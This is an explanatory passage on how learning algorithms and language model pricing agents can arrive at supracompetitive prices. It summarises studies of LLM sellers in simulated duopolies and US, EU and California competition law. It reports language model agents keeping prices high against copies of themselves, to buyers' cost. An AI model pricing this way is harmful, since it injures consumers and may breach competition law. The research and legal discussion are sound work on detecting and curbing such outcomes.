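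*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* models firms that choose quantities. Firms with low profits are more likely to try something new, so outcomes that leave any firm badly off tend not to last. In the long run, this learning process favours equilibria in which the worst-off firm does as well as possible. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe one another well enough, every firm ends up with more than the competitive profit. If they are identical, their profits can come close to a monopolist's. The process is roughly egalitarian among the firms, but it can hurt buyers, who aren't players, just as much as maximising the sum does.

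The same concern has arisen with language models. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether these models would collude as sellers. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes its subject as high prices that arise without anyone designing the agents to collude.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets all the customers. Most standard learning algorithms compete prices down to near cost there. After ten million periods, this had happened in 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, but two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum.

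Whether language models did the same depended on how the researchers deployed them. Models that chose a price every period, after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices, could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Models that saw only summaries and updated their pricing every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers paired different set-ups, one seller sometimes kept its price high while the other regularly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could miss what determines the price.

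These results come from simulated markets with two sellers, and real sellers differ more from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that high prices are harder to sustain when some sellers are less patient than others. In the example with two firms, suppose that if either firm cheats, both go back to selling 4 each forever. A firm then keeps to 3 only if it values the next period at least 53% as much as the present one, so one impatient firm is enough to break the arrangement.

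Competition law in the United States and the European Union mainly prohibits agreements and other coordination between competitors. High prices are not generally illegal in themselves, so it is uncertain how far the law covers algorithms that independently learn to keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and also prohibits coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends. The law is much clearer about competing sellers who agree to deploy agents that maximise their joint profit, because that is an agreement to fix prices. A written contract would be evidence against them, and a court would almost certainly refuse to enforce it.
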